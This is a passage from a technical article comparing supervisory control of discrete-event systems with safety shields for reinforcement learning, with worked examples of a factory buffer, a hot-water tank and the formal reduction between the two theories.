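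$$W=\nu Y.\,\mu X.\,\big(\mathrm{Pre}_\exists(X)\cup F\big)\cap\mathrm{Pre}_\forall(Y).$$

Here $F$ is the set of marked combined states, $\mathrm{Pre}_\exists(X)$ is the set of states from which at least one event leads into $X$, and $\mathrm{Pre}_\forall(Y)$ is the set of states from which every possible uncontrollable event leads into $Y$. The symbol $\nu$ means that $Y$ starts as the set of all states and shrinks, and $\mu$ means that $X$ starts empty and grows. In each round, $X$ grows backwards from the marked states, adding only states whose uncontrollable events all lead into $Y$. When $X$ stops growing, it becomes the new $Y$, and the next round begins.

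In their example, the first round removes two states with no path to a marked state. The second removes two more, one of them marked, because uncontrollable events lead from them to the states just removed. The third removes one more, leaving five. One of the five is unreachable from the initial state under supervision, and standard algorithms would delete it. Schmuck and colleagues keep it so that the supervisor can resume control if a fault puts the plant in that state.

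### When no supervisor exists

For some specifications, safety can be enforced and the plant can complete its tasks, but no supervisor can achieve both. In an example from Ehlers and colleagues, a plant can produce only the events $u$, $c$, $u$, in that order, where $u$ is uncontrollable and $c$ is controllable. It completes a task after $uc$ and another after $ucu$, but the specification permits only $uc$.

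The supervisor can't prevent the first $u$. If it then allows $c$, the plant completes the permitted task but can then produce the second $u$ and complete the forbidden one. If the supervisor forbids $c$, the plant is stuck after $u$ without completing a task.

The algorithm gives the same result. Step 2 removes the state after $uc$, because the uncontrollable $u$ leads from it to a violation. That was the only marked state the specification permitted, so step 3 removes the other two states, including the initial state. Checking the two requirements separately would not have revealed the problem, because a supervisor that forbids $c$ never violates the specification, and one that allows everything is nonblocking.

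The supervisor that always forbids every controllable event is enough to test whether safety alone is achievable, but here it gets stuck after the first $u$. Requiring a supervisor to be nonblocking doesn't by itself rule out a useless one. In the factory, the same supervisor is nonblocking because both machines are idle at the start and that state is marked, but it never lets either machine start.

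### Running time and memory

If the plant has $m$ states and the specification has $n$, the combined automaton has at most $mn$ states. The algorithm searches this whole automaton in each round and removes at least one state in every round except the last. For a fixed set of events, the running time is therefore at most of order $(mn)^2$.

Ehlers and colleagues name two cases in which the complexity falls to order $mn$. In the first, the specification contains every prefix of each of its strings, so every permitted history counts as a completed task and blocking can't occur. In the second, every cycle in the plant passes through a marked state. The plant then can't repeat a cycle without completing a task, so it can block only by running out of permitted events.

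*Games for Efficient Supervisor Synthesis*, by Hausmann, Jha and Piterman, presents a faster method for the general case. For $N$ states and $e$ events, the paper gives the classical algorithm's running time as order $N^2e$, since the algorithm may need $N$ backward searches, each taking time of order $Ne$. The faster method takes time of order $\max(N^2,Ne)$. With 10,000 states and 50 events, this lowers the bound from 5 billion to 100 million, ignoring constant factors.

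The method turns the problem into a Büchi game with two positions for each state. At one, the plant either produces an uncontrollable event or passes the turn to the supervisor. At the other, the supervisor picks an event. The supervisor wins if, infinitely often, the play passes through a marked state or the plant uses its turn to produce an uncontrollable event. The second condition keeps the plant from winning by never letting the supervisor move. An existing fast algorithm for Büchi games finds the states from which the supervisor can win. A maximally permissive supervisor then allows every controllable event that keeps the plant among those states.

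All these times are polynomial in the number of combined states, but that number itself multiplies with every component added to the plant.

A supervisor may use the entire history, but the best one needs only the current combined state. Ehlers and colleagues prove this by considering two histories that lead to the same combined state. After both, the plant can continue in the same ways, and the same continuations are permitted and complete a task. If the best supervisor allowed an event after one history but forbade it after the other, either allowing it would be wrong or forbidding it would be unnecessary. In the factory, for example, $s_1f_1$ and $s_1f_1s_2s_1f_1f_2$ both end with the machines idle and the buffer full, so the supervisor makes the same decision after both. The plant's state alone is not always enough, since the coffee machine needs the specification's half of the combined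 state to count the steps.

The supervisor often needs even fewer states. Whether a door in the maze is open doesn't matter while the animal that uses it is in another room, so many combined states can share the same instructions. Ramadge and Wonham reduce the maze supervisor to two states this way. Two states are also enough for the factory, since the supervisor only has to track whether the buffer is full.

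## How is a shield computed for a learning agent?

Engineers compute a shield by solving a safety game. They find the game's winning region, the states from which the system can always stay safe, and the shield permits only actions that keep the system in that region. Bloem and colleagues already used this method in 2015 for shields that protected hardware designs.

### Shields for hardware

The rules on double greens and emergency vehicles for the traffic lights at the highway crossing each concern a single moment, so a circuit without memory can enforce them by replacing each forbidden output with a permitted one. The rule about the red phase between greens requires memory, because the highway light may turn green after both roads have had red but not directly after the farm road has had green.

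Corrections also make it harder to track the controller's state. Suppose the farm road has green and the controller outputs green for both roads. The shield can change this to green for the farm road alone or to red for both. The controller does not receive the correction and continues from its own internal state, so the shield cannot determine which permitted output would have matched that state. It therefore tracks both possibilities and drops one when a later output contradicts it. If the controller next gives green to the highway alone, the shield treats the faulty output as if it had been red for both roads and does not count a second error.

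Bloem and colleagues also limit the length of each correction. After an error, a "$k$-stabilizing" shield may change the controller's output for at most $k$ consecutive steps. If the controller makes another error during these steps, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, where it still enforces the rules but no longer has to stay close to the controller's output. To find such a shield, they combine automata for the rules, the controller's errors and the shield's deviations into one safety game. They start with $k=1$ and raise $k$ until the shield can win the game. For the traffic lights, $k=1$ was enough, and the computation took a fraction of a second. In the worst case, the running time is exponential in the number of states of the rules' automaton, because the shield has to track sets of possible states.

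Alshiekh and colleagues could drop the recovery periods and the tracking of possibilities. A learning agent observes the state that the executed action led to, so after a correction the agent and the shield continue from the same situation. They added an abstraction of the environment. The traffic-light shield has no model of traffic and treats every input as possible at every moment. A shield for a car near a cliff could not work like that, because no action is safe if the car might be anywhere a second from now.

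### The specification and the abstraction

The running example is a hot-water tank. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in an unknown way, and the agent has to learn to open and close the inflow valve energy-efficiently. The tank holds 100 litres. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second whether it is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

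The construction starts with two automata that read the same sequence of pairs $(l,a)$, where $a$ is an action and $l$ is a label that describes the part of the environment's state that matters for safety. An observer function $f:S\to L$ assigns a label to each state of the Markov decision process. For the tank, the label gives the water level and the action is "open" or "close".

One of them is the safety automaton of the specification, $\varphi^s=(Q,q_0,L\times A,\delta,F)$. An execution satisfies the specification if it never takes this automaton out of the set $F$ of safe states. Engineers usually write the specification in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a system behaves over time, and known algorithms translate safety formulas into automata. In this notation $\mathbf{G}$ means "always" and $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next step". The rule for closing the valve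 is

$$\mathbf{G}\big((\text{open}\wedge\mathbf{X}\,\text{close})\to(\mathbf{XX}\,\text{close}\wedge\mathbf{XXX}\,\text{close})\big).$$

If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must also be closed at the two steps after that.

The other automaton is the abstraction, $\varphi^{M}=(Q_M,q_{0,M},L\times A,\delta_M,F_M)$. It has the same form but describes what the environment can do. Its only requirement is that no sequence of labels and actions that the real environment can produce takes it out of $F_M$. The abstraction may allow sequences that never occur, so it can be finite and coarse even when the real environment has infinitely many states or the engineers know it only roughly. It contains no probabilities. The tank's abstraction divides the level into bands of one litre, records how far the level can move in a second with the valve open or closed, and leaves out the heater.

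### The safety game

A state of the game is a pair $g=(q,q_M)$, with one state from each automaton. At each step the environment player chooses a label, the system player chooses an action, and both automata read the pair:

$$\delta_G\big((q,q_M),l,a\big)=\big(\delta(q,(l,a)),\ \delta_M(q_M,(l,a))\big).$$

The system wins if the play always stays in

$$F_G=(F\times Q_M)\,\cup\,\big(Q\times(Q_M\setminus F_M)\big).$$

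In the states of $F\times Q_M$, the specification holds. In the states of $Q\times(Q_M\setminus F_M)$, the environment has done something that the abstraction rules out, and the system wins even if the specification fails. Without this rule, the environment player could win with impossible moves, such as emptying a full tank in one second. No shield can prevent that, so the calculation would show that no shield exists. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all the states where the abstraction has been violated into a single "paradise state", from which the system always wins. The shield's guarantee holds only while the real environment follows the abstraction, so it ends if a real tank springs a leak.

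*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the standard way to find the winning region. Let $T(g,a)$ be the set of states that may follow when the agent takes action $a$ in state $g$. The algorithm starts with the set $D_0$ of unsafe states and repeatedly adds every state in which each action might lead into the set:

$$D_{j+1}=D_j\cup\{g : T(g,a)\cap D_j\neq\emptyset\ \text{ for every action } a\}.$$

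From a state in $D_j$, the environment can force a violation within $j$ steps. When a round adds no new states, the states outside the set form the winning region $W$. The running time is linear in the size of the game graph. If the initial state is not in $W$, no shield exists, and the review advises lowering the safety requirements.

### Pre-shield and post-shield

Both types of shield use the same winning region. The pre-shield returns every action that leads to a state in $W$:

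$$\lambda_{\text{pre}}(g,l)=\{a\in A : \delta_G(g,l,a)\in W\}.$$

The post-shield receives the agent's action as well and returns a single action:

$$\lambda_{\text{post}}(g,l,a)=\begin{cases}a & \text{if } \delta_G(g,l,a)\in W,\\ a' & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $a'$ is an arbitrary but fixed action with $\delta_G(g,l,a')\in W$. If the agent ranks its actions, the shield makes its own choice only when none of the ranked actions is safe. After each step the shield updates its state $g$ with the action that the environment actually executed.

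The conference version of the paper by Alshiekh and colleagues presents only the post-shield, but pre-shields and post-shields are computed in much the same way. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) derives both from the maximally permissive winning strategy, which allows an action whenever safety can still be enforced afterwards. This strategy is itself the pre-shield. The paper's post-shield keeps the agent's action if the strategy allows it and otherwise offers all the allowed actions.

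The formulas assume that the shield sees the label before anyone chooses an action. In the drawings of the tank's automata, however, each pair combines a valve setting with the level that results from it. If the system player saw that level first, it could win by cheating. Whenever the level fell, it would choose "open". The abstraction rules out a falling level with an open valve, so the game would move to the paradise state. For the tank, the shield therefore has to check an action against every level that could follow:

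$$\{a\in A : \delta_G(g,l,a)\in W\ \text{ for every } l\in L\}.$$

This matches the paper's own description in words, according to which a permitted action leads to $W$ whatever the next observation is.

### The water tank

In the tank's safety automaton, levels from 1 to 99 litres are safe. While the valve is open, the level can rise by up to 2 litres per second but cannot fall, because at least 1 litre flows in and at most 1 litre flows out each second. While the valve is closed, the level can fall by up to 1 litre per second but cannot rise.

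Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, during which the level can rise by $3\times2=6$ litres. The shield therefore forbids opening above $99-6=93$ litres. If the agent opened the valve at 94 litres, the level could reach 96, then 98 and then 100, and the three-second rule would prevent the agent from closing the valve in time.

Closing the valve commits the agent to three seconds without inflow, during which the tank can lose $3\times1=3$ litres. An open valve must therefore stay open while the level is below $1+3=4$ litres. If the agent closed it at 3 litres, the level could fall to 2, 1 and then 0. The shield must block this action even though the level might stay at 3 if nobody draws any water.

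Alshiekh and colleagues report these two thresholds, 93 and 4, and the same reasoning gives two more. Once a setting has lasted three seconds, the agent can change it at any time, so keeping it is safe as long as the next second is safe. A closed valve can therefore stay closed until the level drops below 2 litres, and an open valve can stay open until the level rises above 97 litres. The table gives the complete shield.

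| Valve so far | Levels in the winning region (litres) | The shield forbids |
|---|---|---|
| closed for 3 seconds or more | 1–99 | opening above 93, staying closed below 2 |
| open for 1 second | 1–95 | closing |
| open for 2 seconds | 1–97 | closing |
| open for 3 seconds or more | 1–99 | closing below 4, staying open above 97 |
| closed for 1 second | 3–99 | opening |
| closed for 2 seconds | 2–99 | opening |

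The six rows correspond to the six safe states of the safety automaton. Pairing each with 100 bands for the level gives 600 states. Adding one state for all violations and the paradise state gives 602, the size that Alshiekh and colleagues report for the game. The system can win from most of these states. If the level is counted in whole litres, there are only nine combinations of row and level in which the level is still safe but the environment can already force a violation. In six of them the agent has opened the valve too late to avoid a possible overflow, and in three it has closed the valve with too little water in the tank.

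Since there are only two actions, a post-shield for the tank always substitutes the other one. Computing it took less than a second.

### Why the shield is correct

A shield is correct if no execution violates the specification as long as the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. Alshiekh and colleagues prove correctness by induction over the steps of an execution. The initial state is in $W$. From any state in $W$, at least one action keeps the game in $W$ whatever the environment does, so the pre-shield's list is never empty and the post-shield always has a substitute. The environment executes only such actions, so the next state is also in $W$. Each game state includes a state of the specification's automaton, and $W$ contains no state in which that automaton has left $F$ while the abstraction still holds. A violation can therefore happen only after the environment does something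 the abstraction rules out.

The proof assumes nothing about how the agent chooses among its actions, so the guarantee holds for an untrained agent that acts at random as well as for a trained one.

### What "minimal" means

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes minimally. Suppose the shield forbids an action $a$ after some history. Then the environment player can force a violation after $a$ using only moves that the abstraction allows, and the violation comes after finitely many steps because the specification is a safety property. The proof constructs a second Markov decision process from the abstraction, in which every next label that the abstraction allows is equally likely. Each finite sequence of such labels therefore has a positive probability, including the sequences that lead to a violation, so an agent that takes $a$ after that history risks a violation whatever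 it does afterwards. This second process fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far, so a shield that allowed $a$ could not guarantee safety.

The shield is thus minimal among the shields that enforce the specification in every environment that fits the abstraction, but it may still forbid actions that are safe in the actual environment. Suppose the household with the hot-water tank never draws more than half a litre per second. Closing the valve at 3 litres would be safe, because the level could not fall below 1.5 litres in three seconds. The shield forbids it because the abstraction allows an outflow of 1 litre per second. An engineer who knows about the lower outflow can build it into the abstraction, which reduces the shield's threshold from 4 litres to 2.5.

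*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, defines minimal interference using interference sets. For a given agent, a shield's interference set contains every history after which the shield would forbid or replace something the agent might do. A correct shield is minimal if, for every agent, its interference set is a subset of every other correct shield's. The thesis proves that the shields computed from the winning region $W$ are minimal in any safety game the system can win. A shield that interfered less would have to allow an action that could lead out of $W$. Some agent would choose that action, and the environment could then force a violation, so the shield would not be correct. The minimal pre-shield is unique, but minimal post-shields may differ in the actions they substitute.

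This definition also handles a case that an earlier one, from 2017, got wrong. The earlier definition required a shield to allow any sequence that never violates the specification, even if the sequence leaves the winning region and stays safe only because the environment happens not to force a violation.

Minimal interference applies to each decision separately, so it does not minimize how often the shield steps in over a whole run. The choice of substitute action also affects how soon the agent gets into difficulty again. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, suggest choosing the substitute that leads to the state the most steps away from any unsafe one. Computing these distances takes time linear in the number of states. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, let the user choose between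 a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, and the safe action that the agent values most.

### Computing shields today

Engineers still follow the same steps, and much of the work lies in building an abstraction that is small enough to solve.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues built such a model for two cars approaching an intersection in a driving simulator. It records each car's distance from the crossing, from 0 to 100 metres in steps of 2, and its speed, from 0 to 20 metres per second in steps of 1. That gives $51\times21=1071$ states for each car and about 1.15 million for both. Every half second, each car can accelerate, brake or coast, and the shield must prevent a collision whatever the other car does. To make the model cover the simulator's continuous motion, the researchers overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking power. The shielded car avoided a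 collision in every scenario they tested. In a similar experiment with pedestrians, rounding errors occasionally led to game states where the shield permitted no action, although the car never violated the specification.

Some specifications require the shield to remember earlier states. A limit on a car's acceleration, for example, cannot be checked from its current position alone. With one time unit per step, the acceleration at time $t$ is $s_t-2s_{t-1}+s_{t-2}$, where $s_t$ is the position. Speed depends on two consecutive positions, acceleration on three, and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, on four. The shield can be computed by solving a larger game whose states include recent positions. Cano and colleagues show that for acceleration each game state needs only two positions, rather than three, because the possible next position supplies the third. In general, a memory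 of $k$ states is enough for a limit that involves $k+1$ consecutive states, and they prove that a smaller memory is not always enough. The running time is of order $|S|^{k+1}\cdot|A|$, so each additional derivative multiplies it by the number of states.

A car usually has to respect several of these limits at once. Cano and colleagues save computation time by adding the limits one by one. They first solve the game for speed and discard every sequence of positions from which the car can't keep to the speed limit, so the algorithm never has to examine the acceleration of a car that is already bound to break that limit. They then add the limit on acceleration, and after that the limit on jerk.

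Until recently, users also had to connect the shield to their learning software by hand. Pranger and Könighofer's Python library, TempestPy, automates this step. The user supplies a model of the environment, a safety property and a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model. The library rates every action in every state once, before training, and stores the results. During training it looks up the current state and passes the agent an action mask, or replaces unsafe actions if the user prefers a post-shield. An accompanying tool writes the model automatically for a popular family of grid worlds, but someone still has to build it for other environments.

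Model size remains an obstacle. TempestPy stores every state individually, which its developers say restricts it to small state spaces. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the most advanced methods can handle environments with billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

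## Is a shield the same thing as a maximally permissive supervisor?

For the simplest problems, a pre-shield and a maximally permissive supervisor are the same. They allow exactly the same actions if the specification is a safety property, the shield or supervisor observes every event, and both models are finite and treat the order of moves alike. The terms of the two theories then match as follows.

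| Supervisory control | Shielding | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| plant | abstraction | the abstraction deliberately allows more than the real environment does |
| controllable event | action of the agent | the plant may never produce an allowed event, but the environment executes the agent's action |
| uncontrollable event | move of the environment | the event can come at any moment, the move comes in its turn |
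| event that the plant cannot produce | move that the abstraction rules out | none |
| supremal controllable sublanguage | winning region | a set of histories, a set of states |
| set of events that the supervisor allows | list of safe actions | the set may contain no controllable event, but the list is never empty |
| maximally permissive supervisor | pre-shield | none in the simplest case |
| no counterpart in the basic theory | post-shield | the post-shield picks an action |

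In the row on impossible events, the intersection with $\mathcal{L}(G)$ in the controllability condition corresponds to the paradise state in the shield's game. Because of them, the supervisor or shield does not have to handle events that the model rules out, so its guarantee holds only while the real system follows the model.

### The same safe states

We compare the two algorithms on the combined automaton of plant and specification, with an added violation state that the plant can never leave. Let $\delta(g,e)$ be the state reached from state $g$ by event $e$, and let $U(g)$ be the set of states reachable from $g$ by a single uncontrollable event.

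This automaton becomes a game for a shield if the agent has one action for each controllable event that is possible in the current state, and one more action, "wait". If the agent picks the controllable event $c$, the environment either carries it out or produces an uncontrollable event first. If the agent waits, the environment produces an uncontrollable event, or nothing happens if none is possible. In the notation of the shield algorithm, where $T(g,a)$ is the set of states that may follow action $a$,

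$$T(g,c)=\{\delta(g,c)\}\cup U(g),\qquad T(g,\text{wait})=\begin{cases}U(g) & \text{if } U(g)\neq\emptyset,\\ \{g\} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The shield algorithm adds $g$ to the unsafe set $D_j$ if every action might lead into that set. Waiting is never riskier than picking another action $c$, because any uncontrollable event that can occur while the agent waits can also occur after it picks $c$. The algorithm therefore adds $g$ exactly when some uncontrollable event leads from $g$ into $D_j$. Step 2 of the supervisor algorithm removes $g$ under the same condition. Step 3, which removes states with no path to a marked state, removes nothing here, because with a pure safety specification every permitted history counts as a completed task. Both algorithms start from the same violations, so they end with the same set $W$ of safe states.

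No uncontrollable event leads out of $W$. Picking $c$ in a state of $W$ is therefore safe if and only if $\delta(g,c)\in W$, which is also the supervisor's condition for allowing $c$. The pre-shield's list is

$$\lambda_{\text{pre}}(g)=\{\text{wait}\}\cup\{c\in E_c:\delta(g,c)\in W\},$$

and the supervisor's set is the same except that it contains the uncontrollable events instead of "wait".

The supremal controllable sublanguage is the set of all histories that never leave $W$. This set is controllable because uncontrollable events cannot take the system out of $W$. It is also the largest controllable sublanguage of the specification, because any history that leaves $W$ reaches a state from which uncontrollable events alone can cause a violation, and no controllable sublanguage of the specification contains such a history. The two optimality theorems therefore agree as well. "Maximally permissive"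 and "minimally interfering" both mean that the device forbids an action only if the environment could then force a violation.

### The factory as a safety game

In the factory with two machines and a one-part buffer, the agent can start machine 1, start machine 2 or wait. The environment can finish any running job, even after the agent has chosen to start a machine but before that machine starts.

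The unsafe set begins with overflow and underflow. The first round adds the two states in which machine 1 is working and the buffer is full, because machine 1 may finish and overflow the buffer no matter what the agent does. The second round adds nothing, since waiting is safe in each of the other six states. The supervisor algorithm kept the same six states.

| Machine 1 | Buffer | Machine 2 | Starts that the supervisor allows | The pre-shield's list |
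|---|---|---|---|---|
| idle | empty | idle | $s_1$ | $s_1$, wait |
| working | empty | idle | none | wait |
| idle | full | idle | $s_2$ | $s_2$, wait |
| idle | empty | working | $s_1$ | $s_1$, wait |
| working | empty | working | none | wait |
| idle | full | working | none | wait |

### When waiting is not an option

Whether a shield matches a maximally permissive supervisor depends on whether the agent has a "wait" action. A supervisor may forbid every controllable event, but a shield has to leave the agent at least one action, and in many environments no action corresponds to doing nothing. For example, a car keeps rolling when it neither brakes nor accelerates.

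A supervisor computed for safety alone can fail in the hot-water tank, where the agent has to set the valve to "open" or "close" every second. Suppose an engineer models these commands as controllable events and the changes in water level as uncontrollable ones. The supervisor would allow the valve to open at 97 litres, because the level cannot pass 99 within the next second. If the level reaches 99, the three-second rule excludes closing, and another second of inflow could make the tank overflow, so the supervisor forbids both commands. No further event can then occur in the model, and the specification holds forever, but the water in the real tank keeps rising. The shield avoids this by not opening the valve above 93 litres.

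The supervisor algorithm gives the same threshold if the engineer uses marked states to require a command every second. The engineer marks each state in which the agent has just given a command and leaves unmarked each state in which a command is due. If both commands from a state lead to removed states, that state has no path to a marked one, so step 3 removes it, which has the same effect as the shield's rule that some action must remain. A safety game without a "wait" action thus corresponds to a supervisor problem with a nonblocking requirement, even though the shield's specification doesn't require any task to be completed.

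Ramezani, Krook and colleagues had to deal with the same loophole in *Comparative Case Studies of Reactive Synthesis and Supervisory Control* (2019). They modelled two problems in both TuLiP, a tool for reactive synthesis, and Supremica, a tool for supervisory control. One is a two-player game with a pile of seven sticks. Players take turns removing one to three sticks, and whoever takes the last one loses. The first player can win by taking two sticks and then, whatever the opponent does, leaving just one on the next turn.

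In the Supremica model, only the first player's draws are controllable. A supervisor could keep the first player from losing by forbidding that player to draw the last stick, but the game would then be left unfinished. Ramezani and colleagues prevented this by marking only the state in which the pile is empty and it is the first player's turn, which means the second player has drawn the last stick. Both tools then found the only winning strategy.

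### Picking an action

A post-shield differs more from a supervisor because it picks an action itself, and the basic theory has no device that does this. But an engineer can build one from a supervisor and a selector. The supervisor computes the set of allowed events, and the selector reduces the controllable ones to a single event, keeping the agent's choice if the supervisor allows it and picking a substitute otherwise.

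Schmuck, Moor and Majumdar (2019), in *On the relation between reactive synthesis and supervisory control of non-terminating processes*, use a selector of this kind to turn a supervisor $S$ into a controller that gives one definite output at each step. It has the form

$$S'(\sigma)=E_{uc}\cup\{c\}\quad\text{with } c\in S(\sigma)\cap E_c$$

whenever the supervisor allows a controllable event that the plant can produce. In supervisory control, as they describe it, the supervisor passively observes while the plant executes the events, whereas in reactive synthesis the system drives its environment. They argue that this difference belongs to the interpretation and appears neither in the formal problem statements nor in the algorithms. A supervisor that allows only one event can in effect trigger it.

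The minimal pre-shield is unique but minimal post-shields are not, because a selector usually has several events to choose from. For the same reason, a supervisor that may allow at most one controllable event at a time has no most permissive version. *Compositional Supervisory Control via Reactive Synthesis and Automated Planning*, by Ciolek, Braberman and colleagues, mentions that the field calls such supervisors "directors". Interest in them is growing because a maximally permissive supervisor can require a lot of computation.

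Allowing a single event triggers it only if the plant has to produce some event. In the factory, machine 2 can simply stay idle.

### Forcing machine 2 to start

When the buffer is full and both machines are idle, the supervisor prevents machine 1 from starting because the supervisor cannot force machine 2 to empty the buffer in time.

Suppose that the controller can make machine 2 start, that every job takes at least one second, and that the controller can act within that second. It can then start machine 1 and immediately start machine 2, which empties the buffer before machine 1 finishes. The sequence $s_1f_1s_1s_2f_1$, which the maximally permissive supervisor has to exclude, is now safe.

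The controller needs both the power to force $s_2$ and the guaranteed second before machine 1 can finish. Without that second, $f_1$ might occur before the controller had started machine 2. If the controller had the second but could only permit $s_2$, machine 2 might stay idle until the buffer overflowed.

With both, the number of safe states rises from six to seven. In the additional state, machine 1 has just started, the buffer is full and machine 2 is idle. The only safe action there is $s_2$, and waiting is unsafe. If machine 2 is already working when the buffer is full, starting machine 1 remains unsafe, because machine 2 cannot take another part until it finishes, which the controller cannot force.

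Models for shields often assume both conditions without stating them. The agent acts at every step, and the environment executes that action before making its own move. If an engineer models the factory this way, with jobs that cannot finish before the agent's next turn, the shield allows machine 1 to start when the buffer is full and machine 2 is idle. The supervisor forbids the same action. Both are correct for their own models, but an engineer who used the shield's list of allowed actions to program a supervisor that only permits events could cause an overflow.

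Golaszewski and Ramadge later added forced events to supervisory control theory in *Control of discrete event processes with forced events* (1987). Brandin and Wonham combined forcing with a clock in *Supervisory control of timed discrete-event systems* (1994). Each tick of the clock is an event, and the designer declares some other events forcible. The supervisor normally has to treat the tick as uncontrollable. But if a forcible event is possible and the specification permits it, the supervisor may hold back the tick until another event has occurred. In the factory, suppose $s_2$ is forcible and $f_1$ comes at least one tick after $s_1$. Once machine 1 has started with the buffer full and machine 2 idle, the supervisor holds back the tick. The only other possible event is $s_2$, so machine 2 starts before $f_1$ can occur.

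Under this rule, the specification still has a largest controllable part. Let $K_1$ and $K_2$ be controllable in the new sense, and take a history in $\overline{K_1}$. If $K_1 \cup K_2$ permits no forcible event after that history, then neither does $K_1$, so $K_1$ must permit the tick, and the union permits it too. With forcing and a clock, the supervisor also allows machine 1 to start in the disputed state.

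### Taking turns

The factory shows that the order of moves can decide which actions are safe. Ciolek and colleagues describe the usual conventions in each field. In reactive synthesis, the environment and the system run in lockstep, and several signals can change at the same clock tick. Supervisory control makes no assumption about the relative speeds of the plant's components, and events occur one at a time.

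In a lockstep model of the factory, machine 1 could deliver a part in the same tick that machine 2 removes one, and the designer would have to decide whether this counts as an overflow. When events occur one at a time, their order determines the answer. If the buffer is full, $f_1s_2$ causes an overflow but $s_2f_1$ does not.

A designer can build turns into a plant. The second problem that Ramezani and colleagues modelled has two cars on a circular two-lane road, and the controller steers one of them. TuLiP's algorithm alternates between the two sides automatically, but for Supremica the researchers had to add a four-state automaton in which the other car sets its speed and moves, and then the controlled car does the same. The stick game was less convenient in TuLiP because both players change the number of sticks, but TuLiP lets only one side write to a given variable. The model therefore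 needed extra variables for the draws and for whose turn it was.

In the car example, TuLiP returns a controller with exactly one response to each behaviour of the other car, while Supremica returns a supervisor that often leaves several actions open. A pre-shield resembles the supervisor in this respect, although its algorithm comes from reactive synthesis.

A turn-based game can also represent events that occur in any order, if the environment can act before the agent's chosen event takes effect. The game with the "wait" action does this, following a construction by Ehlers and colleagues.

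### The formal reduction

Ehlers and colleagues translate the whole supervisor problem, including the nonblocking requirement, into a reactive synthesis problem. To incorporate the specification into the plant, they first add a dead state to the specification's automaton. Every forbidden event leads to this state, and no marked state is reachable from it. They then combine this automaton with the plant. The combined plant can still generate everything the original plant could, including violations, but it can never complete a task after a violation. Any supervisor that allows a violation is therefore blocking, so the nonblocking requirement alone enforces the specification.

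This works because the specification $K$ satisfies the closure condition $K=\overline{K}\cap\mathcal{L}_m(G)$. Suppose a supervisor is nonblocking for the combined plant, and the original plant completes a task with the string $\sigma$ under supervision. Since the supervisor is nonblocking, some continuation of $\sigma$ reaches a state marked in both automata. That continuation is in $K$, so $\sigma$ is in $\overline{K}$. The string $\sigma$ is also in $\mathcal{L}_m(G)$, so by the closure condition it is in $K$.

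The next step turns the combined plant into a game graph. Each plant state $x$ becomes a position where the system moves, either to $(x,c)$ for some controllable event $c$ possible in $x$, or to $(x,\bot)$, which stands for forbidding all controllable events. The environment moves next. From $(x,c)$ it can take the transition for $c$ or any uncontrollable transition, and from $(x,\bot)$ only an uncontrollable one. If $x$ has no uncontrollable transitions, $(x,\bot)$ leads back to $x$, so the game can always continue.

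A strategy selects a nonempty set of successors at each of the system's positions. The position $(x,\bot)$ lets a strategy represent a supervisor that allows no controllable event, just as "wait" did for the shield. With $n$ plant states and $m$ controllable events, the game graph has at most $n(m+2)$ positions. The factory's machines have four joint states and the completed buffer automaton has three, so the combined plant has twelve states. With two controllable events, its game graph has at most $12\times(2+2)=48$ positions.

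Ehlers and colleagues write the nonblocking requirement in a branching-time logic, which can distinguish between what will happen and what can happen:

$$\mathsf{AG}\,\mathsf{EF}\,\textit{acc}.$$

Here *acc* holds in marked states. The formula means that at every point of every possible run ($\mathsf{AG}$), some continuation eventually reaches a marked state ($\mathsf{EF}$). For formulas of this form, they prove that a unique most permissive strategy exists whenever any strategy works, and that it depends only on the current position. The most permissive strategy $f$ and the most permissive supervisor $S$ determine each other:

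$$f(x)=\{(x,c):c\in S(x)\cap E_c\}\cup\{(x,\bot)\},$$

$$S(x)=E_{uc}\cup\{c\in E_c:(x,c)\in f(x)\}.$$

The strategy always includes $(x,\bot)$, so it appears to both allow some controllable events and forbid all of them. Ehlers and colleagues accept this as a quirk of interpretation. Adding $(x,\bot)$ to a strategy that already works is harmless because it introduces only uncontrollable events, which were already possible, or a pause.

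A shield's problem can be a special case of the supervisor's. If every state the specification permits is marked, $\mathsf{AG}\,\mathsf{EF}\,\textit{acc}$ requires only that the plant never enter a dead state, and the game becomes a safety game with a "wait" action.

### The unfinished half of the bridge

Ehlers and colleagues say their work does not fully connect supervisory control with reactive synthesis. They link supervisory control to a special reactive synthesis problem that includes a plant and requires maximal permissiveness. The general problem is to decide, for any formula of their logic, whether a most permissive strategy exists and whether it is unique, and to compute it. They define this problem but say they do not know how to solve it. Many formulas have no most permissive strategy, including some that require something to happen eventually.

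They also only sketch how synthesis with a plant relates to classical synthesis, which has no plant. The idea is to put the plant into the formula, as in "if the environment behaves like the plant, the specification holds". This may make the computation much larger, since translating a formula back into an automaton can take exponential space. Shields contain the same implication as an automaton, in which the system wins if the specification holds or the environment has violated the abstraction.

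The 2019 paper by Schmuck, Moor and Majumdar covers both directions between supervisory control and reactive synthesis, for systems that run forever. To solve a reactive synthesis problem with supervisory control, the designer treats inputs as uncontrollable events and outputs as controllable ones, computes a supervisor and applies the selector. This method can fail on a solvable problem because the supervisor must also leave the plant able to meet its own liveness requirements, a condition that is not part of reactive synthesis.

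In the other direction, the controller's output at each step is a set of allowed events, and the environment's next input is an event from that set. Schmuck and colleagues prove that this gives a correct supervisor if the plant is topologically closed, meaning that an infinite sequence belongs to the plant's behaviour whenever all its finite prefixes do. If controllable and uncontrollable events also alternate, the designer doesn't need to translate anything, because the two theories use the same automaton and give the same set of winning states.

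The shields that Alshiekh and colleagues construct fall into this well-behaved class. Their abstraction is a safety automaton, so any violation occurs after finitely many steps. Labels and actions also alternate. The 2019 comparison further requires that the controller and the environment never deadlock. This rules out the loophole in the water tank example, because an impossible pair of level and valve setting would leave the environment with no legal way to continue.

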